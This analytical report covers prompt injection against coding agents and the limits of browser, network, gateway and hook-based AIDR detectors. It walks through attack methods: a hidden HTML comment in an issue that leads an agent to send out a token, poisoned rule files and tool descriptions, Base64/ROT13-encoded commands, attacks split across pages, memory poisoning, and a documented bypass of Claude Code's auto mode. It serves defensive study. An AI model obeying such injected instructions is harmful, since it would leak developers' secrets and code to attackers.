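# Prompt injection against coding agents, and what browser-based and API-level security products can detect

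## How coding agents work and where security products sit

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Developers often run them on their own machines, in a terminal or an editor, where the agent has the developer's own access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run from the command line.

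Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A chatbot that follows them may give a bad answer, but a coding agent may run the attacker's command on a machine that holds source code and passwords. Security companies sell products designed to catch such text in the browser, on the network, in front of the model's API (the interface through which software sends the model requests), or inside the agent's own software. Each product can catch only the text that passes through its location, which depends on how the agent moves text around.

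### The agent loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including assembling the model's input, carrying out its requests and applying permissions. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, has laid out the process for Codex in some detail. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains, the harness begins by building the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step. For Codex this includes:

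- a system message and a set of base instructions
- definitions of the tools the model may use
- a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses the shell tool can reach)
- the user's standing instructions, which the harness gathers from several sources
- a note of the current directory and shell
- the request that the developer typed

Each message carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

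The harness sends all this to the model over the internet. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the context and sends the updated context back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a file. The model asks to run the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. The model asks to read two files, then to edit one of them and run the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports that it has fixed the bug. That took four round trips, and a larger task can chain dozens of tool calls. (Anthropic calls each round trip a "turn"; OpenAI uses the same word for the whole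 exchange from request to final answer.)

The developer's typed instruction is a small part of what the model reads in such a session. The rest comes from files, program output and sometimes the internet. Codex sends the full conversation, unchanged, with each new request, so a hostile sentence that enters the conversation reaches the model again with every later request, at least until the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version to save space.

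The harness can check permissions before it executes a tool call. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer must approve file edits and shell commands. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions in recent versions instead start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. As a result, many commands now run without a person reading them first.

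### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct when the attacker puts it in the prompt, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads. Direct injection is mostly a problem for companies that run public chatbots, where the user may be the attacker. A developer at their own terminal already has all the agent's access, so they gain little by tricking it.

Indirect injection needs no access to the developer's machine. The Hacker News (2026) used the term for a since-patched flaw in GitHub's hosted development environment, where the injected instructions came from an issue (a bug report or request on a project's public page). In an article it sponsored in SC Media, the security firm HiddenLayer says a developer may distrust an odd instruction in documentation, while an agent retrieves the page automatically and works it into its reasoning. HiddenLayer sells defences against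 this, but the difference follows from the agent loop, which puts tool output straight into the context.

Strangers can write much of what a coding agent reads. On a public repository, outsiders can usually open issues and comment on them, and GitHub warns that both can contain hidden messages. Outsiders can also propose changes to any file in the project through a pull request. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a taxonomy from January 2026, lists other carriers of injected instructions: comments in source code, READMEs (a project's introductory files), package manifests, official documentation and screenshots. Packages, the third-party libraries a project downloads, include their own READMEs, manifests and comments.

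Outside tools can also expose an agent to injected instructions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, and an MCP server's results may include text from anyone, for example in a support ticket, a web page or a database row. A tool's description can also contain injected instructions, and the model reads it to learn what the tool does. In the taxonomy, "tool poisoning" means hostile instructions in a tool's description, and a "rug pull" is a tool that changes its behaviour after the user has approved it.

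Rule files deserve separate mention, because their whole purpose is to instruct the agent. These are files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a project records its conventions and which the harness loads at the start of a session. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) models the agent as a function from its input to the code it writes:

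Y = A(X)

Here X consists of the system prompt *s*, the user's prompt *q*, optional outside context *C* and the rule file *r*. The attacker changes only *r*, adding a malicious passage worded so that the file still reads like ordinary project guidance. The passage is meant to make the agent import the attacker's package in place of a legitimate one. The attack can work without the agent running any suspicious command, because the damage is in the code it writes.

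A hostile rule file can sometimes reach an agent without first passing review. *GitInject* (2026) tested agents in automated build pipelines that run whenever someone submits a change. Across four providers and eleven named attacks, the central failure was that configuration files from unmerged contributions reached the agent as guidance from its operator.

### One attack in six events

Suppose a developer opens a terminal and asks an agent to fix issue 123 in a project's public tracker. The issue describes a believable bug. Its raw text also contains an HTML comment, which, as SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* explains, does not appear when GitHub displays the page. The comment contains an instruction to run a command that reads an access token from the developer's machine and sends it to the attacker's server. If the attack works, six things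 happen:

1. The developer types the prompt.
2. The agent fetches the issue, hidden comment included.
3. The harness sends the context, which now contains the issue, to the model.
4. The model returns a tool call with the attacker's command in it.
5. The harness runs the command.
6. The command starts a child process (a program that another program launches), which connects to the attacker's server and sends the token.

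This sequence omits the round trip before event 2, in which the model receives the prompt and requests the issue, but the context contains nothing hostile at that point. The agent might fetch the issue with a shell command or through an MCP server, and some products can monitor only one of those routes.

The scenario is hypothetical, but OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns Codex users about a very similar one. In that example, the issue describes a failing script and includes a request to run it and provide the output. The script sends the latest commit to an outside server. An attacker does not strictly need hidden text, because the instruction is in plain sight and looks like an ordinary request to reproduce a bug.

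The attack also works only if the model obeys, the harness allows the command, and the machine allows the outbound connection. Hosted agents often remove one or more of these conditions. GitHub strips HTML comments from an issue before its Copilot cloud agent receives it, withholds comments by people without write access to the repository, and restricts the agent's internet access. OpenAI turns internet access off by default while the agent works on a Codex cloud task. GitHub's filter does not protect an agent that runs in a developer's own terminal and downloads the raw issue.

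### Sensor positions

A sensor position is the place from which a security product observes. CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview* sets out most of the available ones in a single table. CrowdStrike is a large American security company whose Falcon software runs on its customers' computers, and "collector" is its word for a sensor. Six positions matter for coding agents:

- A browser extension records what people submit to AI websites such as ChatGPT, and what comes back, in browsers that the company manages.
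- A network sensor inspects AI traffic from a computer's desktop applications and command-line programs as well as its browsers.
- An API gateway is a server that a company places between its own software and the model provider, so that requests and responses pass through it.
- An MCP proxy stands between an agent and its MCP servers and reads the tool descriptions, the inputs and the results.
- A hook is a point in the harness that notifies an outside program of an event and may let that program block it.
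- An operating-system sensor watches processes, files and connections on the machine, whichever program started them.

CrowdStrike also offers a toolkit for companies that write their own AI applications, and collectors that import logs afterwards and cannot block anything.

In the example, a gateway is on the path of events 3 and 4, and an operating-system sensor is close to events 5 and 6. A browser extension has no natural place in a terminal session. The hooks in CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* fire before the model processes a typed prompt, before a tool call runs and after it finishes, which puts them at event 1, just after event 2 and just before event 5.

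All of these except the operating-system sensor can be called perimeter products. They inspect text entering or leaving an AI system, from outside both the model and the layer of the machine where commands execute. Hooks are a borderline case because they can stop a command just before it runs, but a product that uses one still judges the command by its text. At any of these positions, the text goes to a detector, which is a classifier or set of rules that labels it as an attack or as harmless. The customer's policy then determines what happens next. CrowdStrike's *AIDR Overview* lists three options: report the text, alter it (by redacting a password, for instance) or block it.

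### Where AIDR products came from

AI detection and response (AIDR) products record AI activity, run detectors on it, and alert or block. The name follows endpoint detection and response (EDR), an established category of software that does something similar for programs on a company's computers.

CrowdStrike is now the vendor most associated with the term, but its product came from Pangea, a start-up, and HiddenLayer had used the term earlier. HiddenLayer (2024) launched "AI Detection & Response for Generative AI" in March 2024 to intercept traffic to and from applications built on language models. Pangea announced AIDR on 29 July 2025, with early access from 31 July. SiliconANGLE's *Pangea launches AI Detection and Response* (2025) listed monitoring in Chrome, an MCP proxy, support for two API gateways and analysis of Amazon cloud logs among the first features. About seven weeks after the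 announcement, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Pangea, for roughly $260 million according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike to Acquire Pangea to Launch AI Detection and Response (AIDR)* (2025). CrowdStrike (2025) made the product generally available under the Falcon name on 15 December 2025, describing prompts as "the new malware". The current product keeps much of Pangea's design. Pangea's documentation already listed browser, application, gateway and MCP collectors, while the Claude Code hooks are an addition.

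Other established firms were buying too. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight such acquisitions in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI, Check Point about $300 million for Lakera, and SentinelOne about $250 million for Prompt Security. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map*, a vendor's own count, shows the pace rising from 13 deals in 2025 to 20 in only part of 2026. About a third of the 466 companies on that map are older security firms that have repositioned themselves.

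So many vendors sell AI detection and response (AIDR) that the term has no settled meaning. Expel's *What is AI detection and response (AIDR)?* (August 2026) includes attackers' own use of AI. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (July 2026) covers threats to and from AI systems and focuses mostly on agents running on employees' computers. Operating-system-level monitoring of those agents was still in pre-beta in July.

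The definitions cover two fairly different purposes. One is to stop employees from leaking data, for example by pasting customer records into a chatbot. The other is to stop attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection. When CrowdStrike (2025) announced its purchase of Pangea, it made roughly the same distinction, between employees' use of AI and companies' development of it. It now sells two subscriptions, AIDR for Workforce and AIDR for Agents. Its detectors serve both purposes. Some look for personal data, encryption keys or mentions of competitors, and others look for malicious prompts, poisoned tool descriptions or invisible characters.

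The two jobs require watching different text. A leak like the pasted records starts with what the employee types, so event 1 is the obvious place to look for it. In the example attack, event 1 is an innocent request to fix a bug, and the hostile text first appears at event 2. Both jobs apply to a coding agent, because it is an employee's tool and also an AI system that outsiders can attack. CrowdStrike divides its products the same way. The Claude Code hooks come with the Workforce subscription, and the MCP proxy, which can watch the same developer's tools, comes with the Agents subscription.

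## Why hostile instructions are hard to filter: the theoretical case

Even if a security product receives the full text of issue 123, including the hidden comment, its detector still has to decide whether the text is an attack. Researchers, AI companies and a government agency have given several reasons why no detector can always decide correctly. Some reasons are stronger than others, and some of the formal results prove less than their titles suggest.

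### One stream of tokens

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written site inserts the visitor's text directly into the query. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. The standard defence is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the query in advance with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and the database receives that text separately and treats it only as a value, never as a command.

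Language models have no such placeholder. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives the request and the hidden line as one run of text. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

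Harnesses label their text, as Codex does with its message roles, but the labels reach the model as more tokens. The model has to learn from training how much weight to give them, and it may learn to rely on other cues instead. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attacks that imitate the style of a model's private reasoning. Rewording the attacks to remove that style cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%, so the models were apparently using style as one way to identify the source of text.

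Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Write *s* for the trusted instructions, *u* for the untrusted text, and C(*s*, *u*) for the probabilities of the model's control decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool. They want the following property to hold:

if *u* and *u′* mean the same thing, then C(*s*, *u*) = C(*s*, *u′*)

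In other words, rewording or re-encoding a text should never change whether the agent runs a command. Their proof that current models cannot guarantee this has three steps:

1. The model converts trusted and untrusted text into vectors in the same space. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible method of telling them apart by their vectors errs ½(1 − TV) of the time. TV, the total variation distance, equals 1 only if the two kinds never overlap.
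2. Untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the control decisions. It has to, or the model could not respond to it at all.
3. A text has endlessly many rewordings, and training covers only some of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The result does not apply to a model that processes trusted and untrusted text separately, or to a system in which outside software decides which tool calls to allow. It also assumes without proof that the two kinds of text overlap in the model's internal states. The third step shows only that training gives no guarantee, not that a successful attack exists. The property is also not quite the same as resistance to prompt injection, since a model that obeyed every injected command, however worded, would satisfy it. In the accompanying experiment, two small models refused the harmful requests under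 all five attack techniques, though the wording of their answers changed.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes one such method, ASIDE, in which the application marks which tokens are data and the model rotates their vectors so that they differ from those of instructions. Red Hat calls the method promising but not yet perfect.

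A detector outside the model may not need any of this to identify where a text came from. The harness fetched issue 123, so it can label the text as an issue rather than the developer's own prompt. But knowing the source isn't enough to decide whether the agent should follow the instructions in the issue.

### Who wrote it, and whose agent reads it

A developer who asks an agent to fix an issue wants the agent to be guided by the issue. Bug reports routinely contain instructions, such as which command to run to reproduce a crash. So a filter that removed every instruction from outside text would remove much of what the agent needs.

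*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe that says to bake at 350°F. The instruction comes from a source nobody has authenticated, but obeying it serves the user's purpose. The framework therefore counts an instruction as an indirect injection only if its source is unauthorised and the resulting action does not serve the authorised objective. A detector that reads only the recipe cannot check whether the action serves that objective.

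Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that says to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should report that sentence without acting on it, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command.

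Whether an instruction on GitHub is an attack depends on who wrote it as well as what it asks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, note that a project may tell its own triage agent to skip an issue, which is just configuration. But an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. They therefore count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. They also searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many were ordinary English, such as "return exactly", and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. A better detector than keyword matching would still have to distinguish quoted attacks from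 live ones.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the argument a short proof. Imagine two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has faked the circumstances that would make it appropriate. Let *q* be the probability that the agent acts. Since it cannot tell the situations apart, *q* is the same in both:

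P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses the legitimate request) = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

An honest bug report and a malicious one might both ask the agent to run the same script from the same kind of website. If a detector has to pass or block the text with nothing else to go on, it will block both kinds of report at the same rate. It must therefore block at least half of the honest reports or pass at least half of the malicious ones.

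The mathematics is trivial, so the argument depends on how often such pairs occur, and the theorem does not show that they occur in every deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that verification can tell the two apart. A product could check the author's standing in the project, inspect the script, or ask the developer. GitHub's cloud agent already applies a rough version of the first check by dropping comments from people without write access. The agent then loses any useful information in those comments, and the check fails if the attacker controls a trusted source. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which the hostile text was in a package of agent instructions that the user had installed and accepted.

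Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two of Meta's detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 emails in matched pairs. The two emails in each pair differed by one clause. For instance, one claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authorisation to send acknowledgements, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless text. Guessing scores 0.5. The test was deliberately hard because the emails contained no phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which such detectors mainly learn to spot, and the detectors did not receive the user's request. Some products don't receive it either, depending on where their sensor sits.

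OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar view from real attacks. It says the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. It reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, though it gives no detection rates. It argues that detecting these attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

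### Text that is harmless until later

So far the detector has had the whole attack in front of it, in the same form as the agent. Often it does not.

Hidden text is the simplest case, and whether a security product can read it depends on where the product collects its input. A detector that receives the raw text of an issue can read an HTML comment, but a product that captures only the displayed page cannot.

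Encoded instructions are harder to filter. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Claude's computer-use feature through a PDF of setup instructions. Claude refused a destructive command in plain text but complied with a version that disguised the command with two simple encodings, Base64 and ROT13, and told Claude to decode and run it. A detector can decode Base64 too, but it has to anticipate each scheme, while an agent can follow whatever decoding instructions the attacker supplies.

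Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter much faster than the model it protects cannot detect some harmful prompts. In their proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter cannot even tell that a request is there. The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption and concerns harmful prompts in general, not injection specifically.

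The result also shows only that some models have this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way. In practice, companies want fast filters and therefore use smaller models, which may fail to decode something that the main model can. Red Hat says researchers have proved that guardrails will always be vulnerable to this. If Red Hat means results like this one, it overstates them.

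An attacker can also split an attack into pieces. Devin, a coding agent, once visited a web page with instructions to start a local web server exposing its files and then visit a second page. The second page had instructions to open the server to the public internet and leak the address. No single page mentions both the files and the internet, so a detector that judges each page separately may let both through.

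Other attacks take effect only after a delay. Chang and colleagues describe one on Microsoft's Copilot that began with a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary the user wanted and asked whether it was helpful. Any answer, yes or no, made Copilot save a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, where it could affect later conversations. In those conversations, the agent may treat the instruction as part of its own memory, and a detector that examines only new documents will miss it.

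For coding agents, the later step is often a download. Willison gives the hypothetical example of a package whose documentation includes an instruction to fetch model files with a certain tool before running the tests. Many legitimate packages include similar instructions. If the tool is malicious, the harm comes from its code, which no text detector has checked.

A product can reduce these problems if it reads raw text, keeps a record of the whole session and examines commands as well as documents. This takes more access and computing time, and perimeter products vary considerably in how much of each they have.

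### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector with very low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. Let *p* be the share of items that are attacks, *r* the detector's recall (the share of attacks it flags) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags). Precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks, is then

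Precision = *r*·*p* / (*r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

If 1 item in 10,000 is an attack (*p* = 0.0001), a million items contain 100 attacks. A detector with *r* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01 catches 99 of them but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless items, so only about 1% of the items it flags are attacks. The table gives this percentage, the detector's precision, for other values of *p*.

| Share of items that are attacks | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
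|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 100 |
| 1 in 3.3 million | 0.003% | about 33,000 |

The last row uses the rate of hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo measured across public GitHub. To reach even 50% precision at that rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 3.3 million.

A company may face a much higher attack rate than GitHub as a whole. If its agents read 1,000 items a month and an attacker plants ten of them, *p* is 1 in 100 and half the alarms are real. The GitHub figure also leaves out attacks written in visible text. The bottom row is therefore not a forecast for a specific firm, though a firm that is not currently a target may well be near it.

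False alarms matter more if the product blocks what it flags. An agent might read 50 items in a long session. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, about 40% of harmless sessions would include at least one false alarm. Vendors can raise the threshold for flagging, but that normally makes the product miss more attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) criticises the research literature for relying on average scores, even though deployment depends on whether detection still works at low false-positive rates.

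### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try again. If a detector misses each attack with probability *m*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts gets past it is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of hostile instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it back to 63%.

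The 63% figure rests on the strong assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same text will block a repeated attack every time, so the attacker has to vary the wording, and similar wordings tend to fail together. The figure is therefore too high for an attacker who guesses blindly, though it may be too low for one who learns from each failure, as later tests with adaptive attackers show.

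Evading the detector is also only part of an attack. At a 1% miss rate, 100 attempts trigger about 99 alarms. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks and may reveal themselves while doing so. This monitoring helps little if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the product.

### The case for imperfect filters

Filters therefore cannot guarantee safety, but few security measures can, and filters may still be useful. Pant and colleagues also say that several layers of imperfect defence remain valuable. They compare the situation to buffer overflows, a class of software flaw that took about three decades of partial fixes to contain.

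A partial defence can still remove most of the risk. Suppose a model obeys 5% of the injections it reads, and a detector catches 90% of them first. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of attacks succeed. The real figure is probably higher, because the detector is often a language model too, and an attack that fools one may fool the other. But the detector still helps if it catches some of the attacks the model would have obeyed, and many attackers will not try anything sophisticated. Red Hat compares such filters to web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites and serve as a safety net for applications that nobody can properly secure.

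The base-rate problem is also less serious when a false alarm does little harm. Thirty-three thousand alarms per real attack would overwhelm a team of analysts, but software can respond to a flag without a person. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering the model's context and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. If the flag is wrong, Claude may just be more careful than necessary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also lists automated scanning and blocking as one of several layers, alongside model training and sandboxing.

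A filter that occasionally misses an injection may be acceptable for an agent that can only edit a test project, but unacceptable for one with the credentials to publish software to millions of people. The NCSC post advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors that can explain how they reduce it. It also suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

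### What the laboratories say

In late 2025, the two largest makers of coding agents both described prompt injection as unsolved. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic said this still represented "meaningful risk" and called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". A month later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It still expected to reduce the real-world risk substantially, partly by training an automated attacker to find weaknesses before real attackers did. Both statements were about browser agents, but coding agents read untrusted text in the same way.

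Anthropic sounded much more confident by August 2026. That month, it made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, the default in most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Willison quotes two of the results. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. In an outside evaluation of 72 injection scenarios, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running auto mode. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had said shortly before that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

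These are good results, and they come from a system that addresses some of the objections above. The auto mode classifier reviews the conversation and checks whether an action matches what the user wanted, so it has context that a filter on incoming text may lack. But even if the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of 0.4%, and at that rate 100 tries would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they were probably not independent, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

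Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that imported a standard Python module. The import made Python load a malicious file from the archive, because it had the same name as another standard module. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command. Willison agreed with a reader who told him this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model had never followed a hostile instruction from the website. A detector that searches text for injected instructions would have found little.

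## What browser extensions and network sensors can see

Vendors' technical documentation is the best public evidence of what text each sensor collects, because it lists which programs a product supports and what the product doesn't cover. A vendor has little reason to invent a limitation, so the gaps it reports are probably real. The documentation is weak evidence that a product catches attacks, because it describes what the detectors look for but not how often they find it.

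### How an extension reads a chat

A browser extension is a program that runs inside the browser and can read or change the pages a person visits. Security extensions need a lot of access. In 2024, for example, Prompt Security's Firefox extension asked for permission to read the user's data on all websites and block content on any page.

According to CrowdStrike's *Get Started with AIDR for Workforce*, its standalone browser extension sends the prompts employees submit on supported sites, such as ChatGPT, to CrowdStrike's servers for analysis. The extension applies any redaction or block before the prompt reaches the AI service, and it also sends the AI's answer to CrowdStrike. Administrators can choose a lighter setting for any site, such as recording only that someone visited.

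CrowdStrike now offers the same functions in a second extension, which works with the Falcon software on the employee's computer. According to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Browser Extension*, this version can block or redact input but only reports on output. Runlayer's *Browser extension*, the documentation for a rival product, explains that its extension has the same restriction because it captures a response after the page has displayed it, when it is too late to remove anything.

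Cato Networks' *What is the AI Security Browser Plugin* describes a plugin that intercepts traffic between the page and the AI service and extracts the prompt. Other tools watch the page's structure (the DOM) for text the user types. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI Prompt* warns that the company's DOM-only control may not work reliably on every AI application, and recommends another control that enforces the policy at several layers of the browser.

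Coverage varies by site because both methods depend on how each site works. Runlayer can block or mask prompts on 14 services, including Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. On five others, including Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, it can only monitor, because it has no safe way to change the prompt before the page sends it. It captures no conversations on pages it doesn't recognise. Sites can also change without warning, which CrowdStrike lists as one possible cause when its extension stops sending data.

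Coverage also depends on the browser and operating system. The Falcon extension runs only in company-managed Chrome and Edge browsers on Windows and Mac. Firefox users need the standalone version. Runlayer supports all three browsers, but Edge doesn't apply the company's extension policy to some profiles signed in with a personal Microsoft account, so Runlayer can't install its extension there. Runlayer's Linux package doesn't include the extension. Prompt Security's product doesn't support Linux browsers either, according to Lenovo's *AI Prompt Security FAQ*, a help page for customers who get the product through Lenovo.

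### Unsanctioned AI use and pasted secrets

Most of these limits matter less for the extensions' main job, which is to stop employees from leaking data. An engineer might paste a configuration file into ChatGPT to ask why a program won't start, and forget that the file contains a database password. The extension can read the password before it leaves the browser, and redact it or block the prompt.

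Detecting sensitive data in an employee's prompts is much easier than detecting prompt injection. Many passwords and keys have a recognisable format, and a careless employee isn't trying to disguise them. A false alarm usually delays the employee by a few seconds. Some detectors match meaning as well as format. Cloudflare's *Custom AI prompt topics* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants to keep a merger secret. Cloudflare's detector can match a prompt that paraphrases the deal without using the word "merger" or naming either company.

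Several products can also distinguish approved from unapproved uses of the same service. Palo Alto Networks lets a company set different rules for its own Claude account and an employee's personal one. Microsoft Purview can warn or block Windows users who try to share sensitive information with outside AI sites.

Security teams also want to know which AI tools employees use without permission, known as shadow AI. CrowdStrike's *Site Access Rules* explains how administrators can report, block or redirect visits to any website, including ones where the extension can't read prompts. ThreatDown, which serves companies that manage other firms' computers, sells an AIDR product. Its first release is limited to discovery, which means it lists installed AI programs, including coding assistants, and connections to AI services, and lets administrators tag each tool as authorised or unauthorised. A company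 could use it to learn that its developers run a coding agent, but not to see what the agent reads.

An extension can also offer some protection against injection. If an employee copies a web page with hidden instructions into a chatbot, the text becomes part of the prompt, and CrowdStrike checks prompts for malicious content. But if the chatbot provider's servers fetch the page, the extension receives only the employee's request and the displayed answer.

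### Agents outside the browser

A browser extension can't see the traffic of an agent running in a terminal or code editor. The agent's harness is a separate program that uses its own connection to the model provider and doesn't open the provider's chat page, so the extension has no page to read or request to intercept.

Vendors divide their products accordingly. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) announces new functions for the Falcon extension and a separate integration for Claude Code through the agent's hooks. Runlayer's policies for local files and shell commands don't apply to web chats.

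Some AI coding happens in the browser. Runlayer's list of fully supported sites includes v0, Lovable and Bolt, where people describe an application on a web page and an AI builds it. Developers can also start coding agents from the browser that run in the provider's cloud. An extension that supports the page might capture the typed request and the displayed result, but it wouldn't receive the files that the agent reads. Anthropic says that Claude Code's cloud sessions normally connect to the developer's repositories from Anthropic's infrastructure, so this traffic never reaches the developer's computer.

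### Inspecting traffic on the machine

A network sensor can cover programs that an extension can't. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes a feature of the Falcon software that intercepts AI traffic on the employee's computer. The list of supported tools includes Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, but not Cursor, a popular AI code editor that CrowdStrike named when it announced plans for desktop coverage.

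The feature has four important limits:

- It runs only on Windows.
- It reports detections but doesn't block or change anything.
- It doesn't send events larger than 1 MiB (about a million bytes) for analysis.
- It ignores file attachments.

The size limit could matter in long sessions, because a harness like Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. A mebibyte is very roughly 250,000 tokens of English text. If the limit applies to the whole request, a session that grew past that size would no longer be visible until the harness shortened the conversation.

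CrowdStrike's documentation is inconsistent about whether the sensor captures the model's responses. A comparison table in *Falcon Endpoint Collector* lists network output as "Not captured", while the newer page on network inspection lists response visibility as a feature of sensor version 8.10. The table mentions only version 7.40 and later, so it probably describes the older behaviour. Sensors older than 8.10 therefore probably capture only prompts. Support for Codex and GitHub Copilot also starts at 8.10.

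A product can capture a response without running a detector on it. CrowdStrike's *Deploy Falcon Endpoint Collector* lists the four rules in a new policy. Two cover browser traffic in each direction, and the other two cover only input from the network, so a customer apparently has to add a rule to run detectors on an agent's responses.

A default setting on the same page has a larger effect on detecting prompt injection. It limits analysis to the user's input and the immediate response, leaving out system messages, tool definitions and "intermediate agentic steps". In a coding session, the agent reads files, issues and program output during those intermediate steps, so by default the product probably skips most of the text that an outsider could have written.

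CrowdStrike's reason is cost. It says agents such as Claude Code generate far more traffic than browser chats, and warns that turning the setting off significantly increases the volume of data and the bill. The agent loop accounts for much of this. If each round trip adds *k* tokens and the harness resends the whole conversation every time, the total it sends over *n* round trips is

*k* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

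If each of 50 round trips adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, but the harness sends about 2.55 million in total because each request includes the whole conversation so far. A product that analysed every request in full would process the same text repeatedly unless it removed the duplicates. It could also raise a new false alarm about the same harmless file with every request.

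### The example attack from both positions

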